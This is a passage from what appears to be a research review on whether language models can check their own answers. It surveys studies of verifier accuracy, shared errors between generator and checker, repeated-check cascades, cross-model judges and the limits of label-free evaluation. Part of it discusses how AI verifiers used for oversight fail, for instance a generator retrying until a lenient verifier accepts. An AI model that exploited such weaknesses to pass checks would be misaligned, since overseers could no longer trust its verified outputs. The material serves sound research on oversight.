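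In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models learned to recognise a right answer before they could produce it, and when they were later trained on unrelated facts, they kept the ability to recognise answers better than the ability to produce them. GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference on real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When offered a score, it accepted right ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time.

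A model can therefore recognize the right answer even when it fails to recall it. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves. A model checking its own answer has to reject a score it has just recalled, which is probably harder.

Their experiments with changing facts also showed one way recognition can fail. After the researchers retrained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve verification overall, as one would expect if the information was missing or muddled.

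### Measuring the advantage

Song and colleagues measured the generation–verification gap, which is how much a model improves by using its own verdicts, on two sets of mathematics problems. Each model answered every problem 128 times. The smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method of checking, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining when the model reasoned about an answer before scoring it. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

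This is encouraging for self-supervision because the same model produced and checked the answers. As models grew, their checking improved enough to remove a larger share of their remaining errors. However, the problems stayed the same, so they were easier for the larger models. The result does not establish that the gap would persist if problems became harder as fast as models improved. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the answers they had approved, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, regardless of model size.

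Hard2Verify tests checking on much harder mathematics. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in 2025. Mathematical experts then labelled 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake. The project took more than 500 hours of human work.

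On all but a few problems, the three models correctly judged a larger share of the steps in their own solutions than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check.

But the comparison sets a low bar. A model that accepts every step it wrote gets the same score for checking as for solving. To beat that score, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Across the benchmark, 58% of the steps were right. A verifier that accepted 95% of these but missed 90% of the wrong ones would still judge 59.3% of all steps correctly, which would make checking look easier than solving.

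The benchmark's averages across all three generators imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 88% of right steps and caught about 79% of wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44% of wrong steps and the older GPT-4.1 only 14%, though both accepted nearly all the right ones. The weak verifiers therefore failed mainly by accepting wrong steps, which is worse for oversight than rejecting right ones. The best verifier, GPT-5, averaged 87% across the two rates, so useful checking was possible even on these problems. But the ranking of the verifiers roughly followed their ability to solve hard mathematics, which makes it doubtful that a model's ability to check can far exceed its ability to solve.

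Verifiers did better when they used more computing power to think for longer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 at low reasoning effort and 75 at high, on a scale that penalises an imbalance between the two rates. A majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller model made almost no difference. DeepSeek's labelling procedure could still benefit from repetition, because it looks for any confirmed fault instead of taking a simple vote.

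### Harder problems

Problem difficulty, subject and generator strength can all change between training a verifier and using it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separate the effects of difficulty and generator strength. They used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by the generators' average failure rate on it.

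On harder problems, the verifiers accepted fewer right answers but did not consistently accept more wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the verifiers often solved a problem themselves and compared the results. As problems became harder, the verifiers' own solutions were wrong more often, which led them to reject right answers. On hard problems, 39% of the mistaken rejections contained such an error.

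When a verifier rejects more right answers, the answers it accepts become less reliable, so this error is less safe than it sounds. In the earlier example, where only 5% of attempts were right, 20% of the accepted answers were right. If that verifier accepted 70% of right answers instead of 95%, and the same share of wrong ones, only 16% of the accepted answers would be right.

Zhou and colleagues used models without special training as verifiers. Around 2024, researchers began studying whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones, which is known as easy-to-hard generalisation. This approach starts from reliable labels on easy problems, so it is closer to the position of a developer training a verifier than the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, in which the labels contained errors. Sareen and colleagues cite *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, by Sun and colleagues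 (2024), as evidence that a trained verifier can help a separate generator with problems harder than those the verifier was trained on.

RL^V trains one model to both solve problems and check solutions. After training on MATH, the model was tested on MATH², where each problem requires two distinct skills from MATH. It beat a model trained only to answer, however many solutions each generated per problem. But part of the gain came from better first answers, so the result does not measure checking alone.

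Two of their other results isolate checking better. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to verify was much more accurate as a verifier on AIME 2024 than one that was only asked to judge. In the second, a trained verifier scored solutions by the original, untrained model. Its scores improved the final accuracy by about 5% over a simple majority vote, although it had never trained on that model's solutions. But the untrained model was a weaker generator than the one used in the verifier's training, so this test didn't measure how well the verifier checks solutions from stronger models.

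*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) measures more clearly how much checking skill is lost on harder problems. A model was given geometry problems, each with a written list of the known facts, and wrote 16 solutions to each problem, all ending in a number. A verifier with 7 billion parameters scored the solutions, and the scores were used as weights in a vote on the answer. Problems counted as easy if the standard solution had one step, medium if it had two or three, and hard if it had four or more.

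| | Easy and medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.4% | 42.9% |
| Verifier trained on easy and medium problems | 71.0% | 46.2% |
| Verifier trained on all three levels | 69.8% | 53.4% |
| Right answer among the 16 | 88.6% | 79.4% |

The verifier trained without hard examples added 3.3 points on hard problems, almost as much as the 3.6 points it added on easy and medium ones. But hard problems left more room for improvement. The last row shows the highest score that any method of choosing answers could reach. The verifier closed 17% of the gap to that score on easy and medium problems but only 9% on hard ones. When its training included hard examples, the verifier added 10.5 points on hard problems and closed 29% of the gap.

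The 3.3-point figure is uncertain because it comes from one training run and amounts to six of 184 problems. The larger gain is an average of three runs. More training data probably does not fully explain the difference, because a verifier trained only on hard problems did about as well on them. That verifier did worse on easier problems, so skill did not fully transfer from hard problems to easier ones either.

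Including hard examples in training did not solve the problem for even harder ones. Yue and Qu also tested 441 problems with more starting facts and slightly longer solutions, most of which a specialised geometry program had failed to solve. On these, the verifier trained on all levels added only 4.4 points to the majority vote. Part of the drop may be due to the use of a different generator. At least one of the 16 solutions had the right answer for 69% of the problems, but the weighted vote chose that answer for only 38%. It did so about 5% of the time when exactly one solution was right, and 76% of the time when at least three were.

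Some of the loss comes from voting, because a right answer that appears only once can lose to a common wrong answer even when the verifier is good. Choosing the highest-scoring solution avoids this, but when only one solution was right, this method picked it just 15% of the time. Sampling 16 solutions instead of 8 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60% to 69%, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose by only 0.1 points.

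### A new subject

Sareen and colleagues also tested their model on graduate-level physics questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. With 512 solutions per question, its accuracy was more than 10% higher than that of the model trained only to answer. This is evidence of transfer to a new subject, but physics is a favourable case because much of it consists of mathematical reasoning. The model's first answers had also improved, as they had on MATH².

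Transfer was weaker for Pan and colleagues' verdicts on science questions and for Damani and colleagues' confidence reports on unfamiliar subjects.

The effect of problem difficulty also depends on the subject. On hard verbal reasoning problems, Zhou and colleagues' verifiers did worse than chance, and those that were better at solving such problems were no better at checking them. In mathematics, better solvers were also better checkers, at least among the weaker verifiers.

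Reliable labels are most plentiful in mathematics and programming, so a developer would probably want to train a verifier there and use it in other subjects. This could work where wrong answers contain a contradiction or a bad inference, but not for a question like whether a new diet prolongs life, because an argument with no logical errors can still be wrong about how the diet affects the body.

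### A stronger generator

How often verifiers missed errors depended more on the strength of the model that wrote the answer than on the difficulty of the problem. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers.

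With a false acceptance rate that high, the verifier's acceptance is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that 20% of a generator's answers are right and the verifier accepts all of these. If it also accepts 32% of the wrong answers, 44% of the answers it accepts would be right. If it accepts 83% of the wrong answers, that share would fall to 23%, barely above the 20% without a verifier.

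Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Strong ones tend to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The number of flaws may matter too. A verifier that notices each flaw 40% of the time accepts only 8% of proofs with five flaws but 60% of proofs with one. So a verifier can accept a larger share of a stronger generator's wrong answers even if it is just as good at spotting each flaw.

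Replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o made little difference for strong generators, because neither verifier improved their accuracy by more than about ten points. Song and colleagues likewise found that the gap grows with the verifier's ability and shrinks with the generator's. In the geometry study, a larger generator produced the right answer in at least one of its 16 solutions on 2.8% more of the problems, but the accuracy of the verifier's choices rose by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

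Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a verifier trained to score individual steps in mathematical solutions, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older benchmark, and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify combines harder problems, solutions from stronger models and far more proofs, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the lower score. Still, the gap is a reason not to judge a verifier by a benchmark easier than its intended use.

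Self-supervision makes this shift unavoidable, because training is meant to make the generator stronger. As the generator improves, the verifier's labelled examples become outdated even if the problems stay the same. A developer can retrain the verifier on new solutions, as Shao and colleagues did, but someone or something has to label the subtler errors. The best counterargument is that a model gets better at checking as it gets better at answering. Song and colleagues' scaling results support this for fixed sets of problems, and GPT-5 was much better than older models at finding errors in frontier solutions. Neither result shows whether checking would improve fast enough in a training loop that made problems harder as the model improved.

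### What learning theory can guarantee

Researchers use learning theory to work out how many labelled examples a learner needs before its error rate is likely to be low. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) apply it to verifiers that read a solution step by step and point to the first faulty step.

In the simplest case, a developer has a list of |H| candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The developer tests them on m labelled solutions drawn at random and keeps one that makes no mistakes. A candidate with a true error rate of at least ε passes by luck with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The chance that any such candidate passes is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is no more than δ if

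m ≥ (1 ÷ ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1 ÷ δ))

With a million candidates, about 1,700 labelled solutions are enough for 95% confidence that the chosen verifier has an error rate below 1%. If every possible setting of a language model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters counted as a candidate, the same formula would require nearly 8 trillion labelled solutions. Real models may learn from far fewer, but the formula would not then guarantee a low error rate.

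The guarantee also covers only solutions drawn at random from the same source as the labelled ones. Balcan and colleagues point out that ordinary use can break this condition. A generator that is told its solution failed can keep trying until the verifier accepts one. If a verifier wrongly accepted 1% of faulty solutions, it would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 independent faulty solutions.

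They therefore define a stricter standard, under which a verifier must, on most problems, reject every faulty solution, however the generator produced it. Such a verifier can be learned from correct solutions alone, under some further assumptions. If each problem has only a few approved solutions and the developer sees them all, the number of examples needed still grows with the logarithm of |H|. If there are many correct solutions and the developer sees only one at random, the number can grow roughly in proportion to |H|.

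The stricter standard would protect against a stronger generator and repeated attempts, but not against a change in the problems, because it still applies only to most problems from the source used in training. Suppose that one candidate checker checks every step of a proof and another checks only the first 20. If no training proof is longer than 20 steps, both are perfect in training, and the developer could not tell from any number of such examples which to choose. Harder problems may need longer proofs, and only the first candidate would work on those. Whether a model's skill at checking carries over to harder problems depends on which rule it happens to learn, so only experiments can establish whether it does.

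### From solved problems to open ones

Experiments on hard problems with known answers can give stronger evidence that skill at checking does not carry over than that it does. If a verifier approves most wrong answers to solved problems, there is little reason to expect it to do better on open ones. If it does well, its success may still depend on something that open problems lack.

Zhou and colleagues' verifiers often checked answers by solving the problems themselves, which would be useless for problems they could not solve. On mathematics problems that generators solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, verification accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%, even as the verifiers got better at solving problems. Open problems would be harder still. Wu and Raghunathan's tests come closest to that case. Their trained verifier helped with problems that the generator had never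 solved, but people already knew all the answers.

A verifier may also have seen a published answer in training. Pandit and colleagues reduced this risk by using recent competition problems, mostly ones that require a proof, where knowing the result is not enough to check a solution.

Labels based on a known final answer can also be misleading. Yue and Qu's verifier learned to predict whether a solution ended in the right number. They had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning in 195 solutions with right answers, without telling it which answers were right, and it found the reasoning sound in 12. The sample was not representative, and about 12% of its objections concerned details of a diagram that the written description left unclear. But human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the judgements they checked. A verifier trained on such labels can do well by recognising plausible numbers, without learning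 to tell a valid argument from an invalid one.

The tests are therefore better evidence about open problems when correctness can be judged from the work itself. A step in a proof is valid or invalid whether or not anyone has proved the theorem before, so a verifier's performance on expert-labelled proofs of hard known results is reasonable evidence of how it would do on new proofs of similar length and style. The best verifiers did fairly well on the labelled proofs. The evidence is weaker for proofs that rely on unfamiliar methods, and much weaker when the verifier has learned only from final answers. Success at finding flaws in mathematics is almost no evidence that a verifier can recognise a true prediction about the world, such as one about the effects of a new diet.

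## Do the checker and the generator make the same mistakes?

Researchers often test a verifier on wrong answers from several models. In self-supervision, the verifier reads only its own answers, so its average result on such a test can mislead. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of wrong answers from six models, one of which is the verifier. If the verifier accepts 10% of the wrong answers from the other five models and 70% of its own, its false acceptance rate on the test is 20%, but the relevant rate for self-supervision is 70%.

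Shared errors could produce such a gap. A model that has learned a false theorem may use it in a proof and then find nothing wrong with that step when it checks the proof. A model that misreads a question may check its answer against the same misreading and so miss the error.

### Why repeated checks stop helping

The benefit of requiring several passing checks, as DeepSeek did with its 64 analyses per proof, depends on how the false acceptances are spread across the wrong answers.

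Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of its generator's wrong answers and, for simplicity, all of the right ones. If every wrong answer has an independent 20% chance of passing each check, only about 3 in a million will pass eight checks. But if 10% of the wrong answers always pass and the rest pass each check one time in nine, the average is still 20%, yet about 10% of the wrong answers will pass all eight. The table shows the effect on a hard problem where only 5% of the generator's answers are right.

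| Number of checks | Wrong answers that pass, independent errors | Accepted answers that are right | Wrong answers that pass, 10% always accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| 2 | 4% | 57% | 11% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 87% | 10% | 34% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | over 99.99% | 10% | 34% |

After one check, the two verifiers look identical, because each accepts 200 of 1,000 wrong answers. But the second verifier will accept 100 of its 200 every time. If it checks again, it rejects about 89 of the other 100, and nearly every remaining wrong answer is one it cannot catch.

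Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, develops this into a general theory. A verifier cascade is a series of checks that an answer has to pass in full. Han gives each wrong answer its own probability α of passing a check. If the verifier accepts every right answer, then after k checks

odds that an accepted answer is right = original odds ÷ average of α^k

When α is the same for every wrong answer, the average of α^k shrinks exponentially and the odds improve just as fast. But if some wrong answers have an α of 1, the average can't fall below their share of all wrong answers. That share is 10% in the example, so however many checks are run, the odds can improve at most tenfold, from 1:19 to 10:19, which is the 34% in the table.

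Repeated checks can remove fewer errors than expected even if no wrong answer is certain to pass. In one of Han's examples, half of the original answers are right, the verifier accepts 30% of wrong ones on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After ten checks, 1.8% of the accepted answers are still wrong. A developer who assumed independent errors would expect 0.0006%.

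Extra checks can also do harm, because real verifiers reject some right answers. Han works through a case in which the verifier accepts 67% of right answers on average, but very few right answers pass almost every time. The share of accepted answers that are right rises to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty. By then, the checks are removing right answers faster than the wrong answers that keep passing.

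A developer can estimate the correlation fairly easily on problems with known answers, by asking the verifier twice about each of the generator's mistakes. Han stresses that these must be the generator's own mistakes, since using another model's would measure something else. The limit on what checking can achieve is much harder to estimate. Han simulated two verifiers that differed only in how they treated the most deceptive 10% of wrong answers. The first always accepted these answers, and the second accepted them 97% of the time. With enough checks, the second would become fully reliable, while the first would stay at 91%. The two were barely distinguishable with five verdicts per answer, because an answer that passes each check 97% of the time passes all five 86% of the time. It took 50 verdicts to distinguish them clearly.

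Han's theory predicts how much shared errors would matter, but Han tested it only on simulated data and knew of no measurement of how strongly errors correlate between a real generator and verifier.

### Judges that fall for the same answers

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language models, acting as separate judges, on answers that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to the MATH-500 problems. On average, the judges accepted 51% of the wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. If every judge had accepted wrong answers at that 51% rate and erred independently, about 15% would have passed that many.

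A majority vote amplifies such agreement. If 60% of judges accept a wrong answer, a majority of nine randomly chosen judges will accept it about 73% of the time. If only 40% accept it, the majority will accept it about 27% of the time. On MATH-500, replacing one verdict with a majority of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. It also raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra verdicts barely changed the final accuracy.

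On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts did help. The checker accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, this raised the accuracy of the chosen answer by 4.8 points. Repeated checking can therefore be worth the extra compute, but a developer needs labelled answers to find out whether a given task resembles GPQA or MATH-500.

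One way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent verdicts would carry as much information. If n verdicts have an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number of verdicts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, applied this formula to one rule-based program's verdicts on eight answers to the same question, rather than to several verdicts on one answer. Overlap among such verdicts matters when they serve as rewards. The program's errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight verdicts were worth about 1.7 independent ones. Some of that correlation may reflect differences in question difficulty, which Xin did not try to separate out. The program was also not a language model judging its own work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that errors in the reward will average out within a group of answers.

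### Do models favour their own errors?

To test whether a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes, researchers have to compare how it judges them with how it judges other models' mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for six small open models that can read images, using five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

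Leniency toward wrong answers in general could explain that figure. Jin and colleagues therefore had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written each one. Their statistical analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds ratios between 2.3 and 8.5. If a verifier accepted 60% of comparable errors by other models, it would accept about 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.3 and about 93% at 8.5.

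To test whether seeing the proposed answer influenced the verifier, the researchers hid the answer and had the model solve the problem again. When the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. Checking answers this way let through even more wrong ones than asking the model whether its answer was right.

The verifier might also be relying too little on the image. When the researchers replaced the image with a similar one from the same dataset, the verifier still accepted 66% of the wrong answers it had accepted before and 70% of the right ones. The original image affected some verdicts, but it did little to help the verifier tell right answers from wrong ones.

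When the models used their verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Of the answers that started out wrong, the models corrected no more than 6%. Between 67% and 96%, depending on the dataset, were still wrong at the end and the models accepted them.

For these models, the verifier's errors coincided with the generator's. But the result may not hold for larger models or other kinds of task. Reading a medical image offers few of the shortcuts that make some mathematical answers easy to check. Jin and colleagues also found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on general images than on medical ones. In addition, the researchers had not trained these models to verify their own answers.

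### Missing a mistake or leaving it alone

A model might also accept a mistake that it can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested for this by inserting the same mistake into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. If the model reached the right answer only when the mistake was in the user's message, it had the knowledge to correct the mistake but did not use it in its own reply.

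The mistakes ranged from slips in trivial sums to genuine errors in solutions written by language models. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

A model that corrects 80% of the user's mistakes and 28% of its own, for example, has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. For two of Anthropic's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 52.5% and 41.4%.

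Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this blind spot by 89% on average. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Tsui found that their training data was full of words like "wait" and "however", which were almost absent from the data used for ordinary models. The ordinary models seem to have been trained on few answers that were corrected halfway through.

This is good news for self-verification, because it suggests that a better prompt is enough to catch some missed errors. But the 64.5% comes from mistakes that Tsui inserted, many of them simple. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to catch the rest, no matter who seemed to have made them.

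The blind spot also cannot explain the preference Jin and colleagues measured. Their verifiers read each answer in a fresh conversation that did not say who had written it, which should have removed any reluctance to correct their own replies. The preference must have come from something in the answers. When a model solved the problem again, 79% of the errors recurred, which suggests a shared cause.

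### Forcing the check to find something new

If solving the problem again tends to repeat the mistake, a better check would look for a specific fact that could prove the answer wrong. Jin and colleagues built a procedure called MirageCheck around this idea. Suppose a model answers that a mass is in the left lung. The model first answers again without access to that answer, and might give the right lung instead. It then turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side of the image the bright area is on. A fresh copy of the model gets only the image and that question, and writes an observation. Finally, the model gets the observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the one the observation supports.

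The same model carries out every step, with no extra training and no reference answer. The procedure applies only to answers the model has already accepted and withdraws that acceptance unless the observation supports the original answer.

In the comparison of methods, plain self-checking accepted 73% of wrong answers on average, and MirageCheck accepted 40%. The best existing alternative, in which the model describes the relevant evidence before it sees the proposed answer, accepted 59%. In the five-round revision experiment, plain self-checking had lowered accuracy, but MirageCheck kept it at 41.3%.

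The gain is smaller than the drop in false acceptances suggests, because MirageCheck also rejected more correct answers. The reported averages imply that acceptance of correct answers fell from about 84% to 62%. For a model that is right 41% of the time, roughly the average in these tests, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise from about 45% to 52%. The revision experiment is consistent with this: with MirageCheck, revising answers based on the verdicts no longer made them worse, but it hardly corrected any.

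Even so, the result matters because the method used no outside evidence. Some errors that the generator and checker share evidently come from how the model approaches the whole problem, and the same model can avoid them by answering a narrower question. The method should work best when an answer has consequences that are easy to observe. It helps less when the model misreads the image the same way each time, because the new observation would also be wrong.

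### Using a verifier from another family

Han recommends making the verifier less like the generator, for instance by using a different model family or another source of evidence, instead of adding more checks. A model from another developer can replace human labels just as well as the generator can, but then the generator is no longer strictly supervising itself.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a simple way to use one model to check another. The first model answers a question, and the second calculates how surprising each word of the answer is, given the question and the words before it. The second model doesn't generate any text or need labels. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that date a low probability.

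On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the second model assigned a lower probability to a wrong answer than to a right one in 73% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The answering model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer in only 59%. The second model did not need to be much more accurate than the first, because the size of this improvement was unrelated to the gap in their accuracy. When OLMo-7B answered and the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B read its answers, the figure was 90%, compared with 50% for OLMo's own uncertainty.

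The advantage was smaller on arithmetic word problems, and for some pairs of models on a trivia test, the second model did worse than the first model's own uncertainty. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters. The comparison is also weak evidence about trained self-verification, because the answering model was never trained to judge its answers. A second model could still be the better choice, but showing this would require it to outperform a trained verifier.

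A different family may also be less different than it seems. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 80% of questions whatever their weaknesses, so simple agreement makes accurate models look alike. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

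similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 other models' answers to difficult questions, without reference answers. All the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. It fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, when the researchers controlled for differences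 in accuracy.

In a comparison of 130 models on two multiple-choice tests, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, using a checker from another model family will help less as models improve. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and multiple-choice results may not predict how similar models' mistakes are in long proofs or programs, which can go wrong in many more ways.

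Other results also suggest that different models make the same mistakes. Han cites Kohli's *Nine judges, two effective votes* (2026), in which nine leading models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges. Iyengar found that models from different developers tend to fail on the same mathematics problems. If Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B had failed independently, using both should have raised accuracy by about 5 points, but the gain was only 1.6.

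Failing on the same problems is less serious than making the same mistakes, because two models that get a problem wrong in different ways might still reject each other's answers. Goel and colleagues' measure captures this difference, and they found that a large model trained on a smaller model's labels improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. Differences in accuracy explained part of this link, but it remained after they controlled for accuracy. A verifier from another family therefore seems worth using where one is available, but a developer should measure how often it accepts the generator's errors before relying on it.

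### What training on a model's own errors can remove

Trained self-verification has an advantage over the untrained verifiers used in most of these studies. The model trains on its own answers, including mistakes it would otherwise accept. If a reference answer exposes one of these mistakes, training penalises the model for accepting it. Training can therefore remove some of the errors that the generator and checker share, at least where labels exist.

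Average accuracy does not show which errors the training has removed. The table again uses the verifier that always accepts 10% of wrong answers and assumes that 5% of all answers are right.

| Effect of training | Wrong answers always accepted | Chance that each of the others passes | Average false acceptance rate | Accepted answers right, one check | Accepted answers right, many checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
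| None | 10% | 1 in 9 | 20.0% | 21% | 34% |
| Removes half of the errors always accepted | 5% | 1 in 9 | 15.6% | 25% | 51% |
| Catches more of the other errors | 10% | 1 in 18 | 15.0% | 26% | 34% |

On a standard test, the verifier in the last row would look slightly better than the one above it. With repeated checks, it would be much worse than that verifier and no better than before training.

Published results on trained verifiers mostly cannot distinguish these cases. After training, for instance, a larger share of the solutions that Wu and Raghunathan's verifier accepted were right, but either kind of improvement could contribute to that. They did not report whether the wrong solutions it still accepted would pass every time it checked them.

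Tsui came closest to measuring this directly, in an experiment that trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The table shows the model's blind spot before and after this training, and how often the trained model reached the right answer.

| Type of mistake | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Right answer, user's mistake | Right answer, model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
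| Slips in trivial tasks | 83% | 9% | 68% | 62% |
| Errors inserted into word problems | 97% | 35% | 56% | 36% |
| Genuine errors by language models | 89% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Less than 2% of the training examples were mathematical, yet the model became much better at correcting mathematical mistakes in its own replies. The habit of checking its own work evidently carried over to subjects the training hardly covered. This is the most hopeful result for self-supervision on this question.

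The last row shows the limit of that habit, since a model that has learned to look again will still miss an error if it does not know what is wrong. After training, the model treated genuine errors in its own reply much more like errors in the user's message, but it still recovered from only 30% of those in the user's message. It may have noticed more than 30%, because recovering takes more than noticing a mistake.

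A second concern is that training also changes the generator. In the best case, a model that learns from a label that a theorem is false stops using the theorem and stops accepting proofs that use it. The remaining shared errors are then the ones that no label exposed. Using the verdicts as rewards on unlabelled problems would reinforce these errors. They are systematic, and Wilson and colleagues found systematic errors more harmful than random ones. The improved generator may also make subtler mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues found with stronger models, so the errors measured before training would no longer be the relevant ones.

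Researchers could test this directly by leaving one type of error, such as overlooking a case in a proof, out of the verifier's training and using the model's other mistakes instead. They would then have the trained verifier check each mistake of the omitted type many times, and do the same with similar mistakes by unrelated models. If the share of the model's mistakes that pass every check fell to the level for the other models' mistakes, training would have removed shared errors of a type that was never labelled. If only the labelled types became easier to catch, exposing each new kind of shared error would require outside evidence.

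## How could anyone tell that the checker still works where people cannot check?

Suppose a model checks 1,000 of its own answers to questions that nobody else can answer, and accepts 600 of them. Nearly all of the 600 are right if the model is a good verifier, but most may be wrong if the same misconception affects both its answers and its checks. The verdicts could be exactly the same in either case. Researchers could tell these cases apart in the experiments described so far because they had reference answers or experts to consult.

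### What a model's outputs leave open

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) states this difficulty as a theorem about calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The theorem applies to every estimate of that error made without labels, whether the estimate uses stated confidence, agreement among samples or another model's opinion.

Suppose a model gives 500 answers with 90% confidence and 500 with 60% confidence. The table shows three possible worlds with the same questions, answers and stated confidence. They differ only in which answers are correct.

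| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right among answers given with 90% confidence | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Right among answers given with 60% confidence | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Right among all answers | 75% | 45% | 45% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An estimate based only on the outputs must be the same in worlds A and B, even though the true calibration error is 0 in A and 0.30 in B. The safest estimate is 0.15, which is off by 0.15 in both. In general, if the true calibration error could be either 0 or δ, an estimate made without labels must be off by at least δ/2 in one of the two cases. Collecting more outputs doesn't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

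Verdicts can still rank answers without contradicting the theorem. In world B, the model overstates its accuracy by 30 points, but the answers it gives with 90% confidence are still right twice as often as the others, so its confidence helps in choosing among answers. Wang tested three real models on MMLU and found that each one's more confident answers were more often right, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. But Wang needed MMLU's answer key to find this out. World C has the same outputs, accuracy and calibration error as world B, but its more confident answers are right less often.

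Wang also applies the result to any model acting as a judge, however capable. That goes too far, because the proof of the result assumes that the truth can vary while the questions and answers stay fixed, which is impossible in arithmetic. A judge can find out whether 8,051 is the right answer to 83 times 97 by multiplying, and a verifier that reads a complete proof can in principle find out whether it is valid. The overseer still has to know whether this particular verifier does so reliably, and cannot learn that from more of the same verifier's verdicts.

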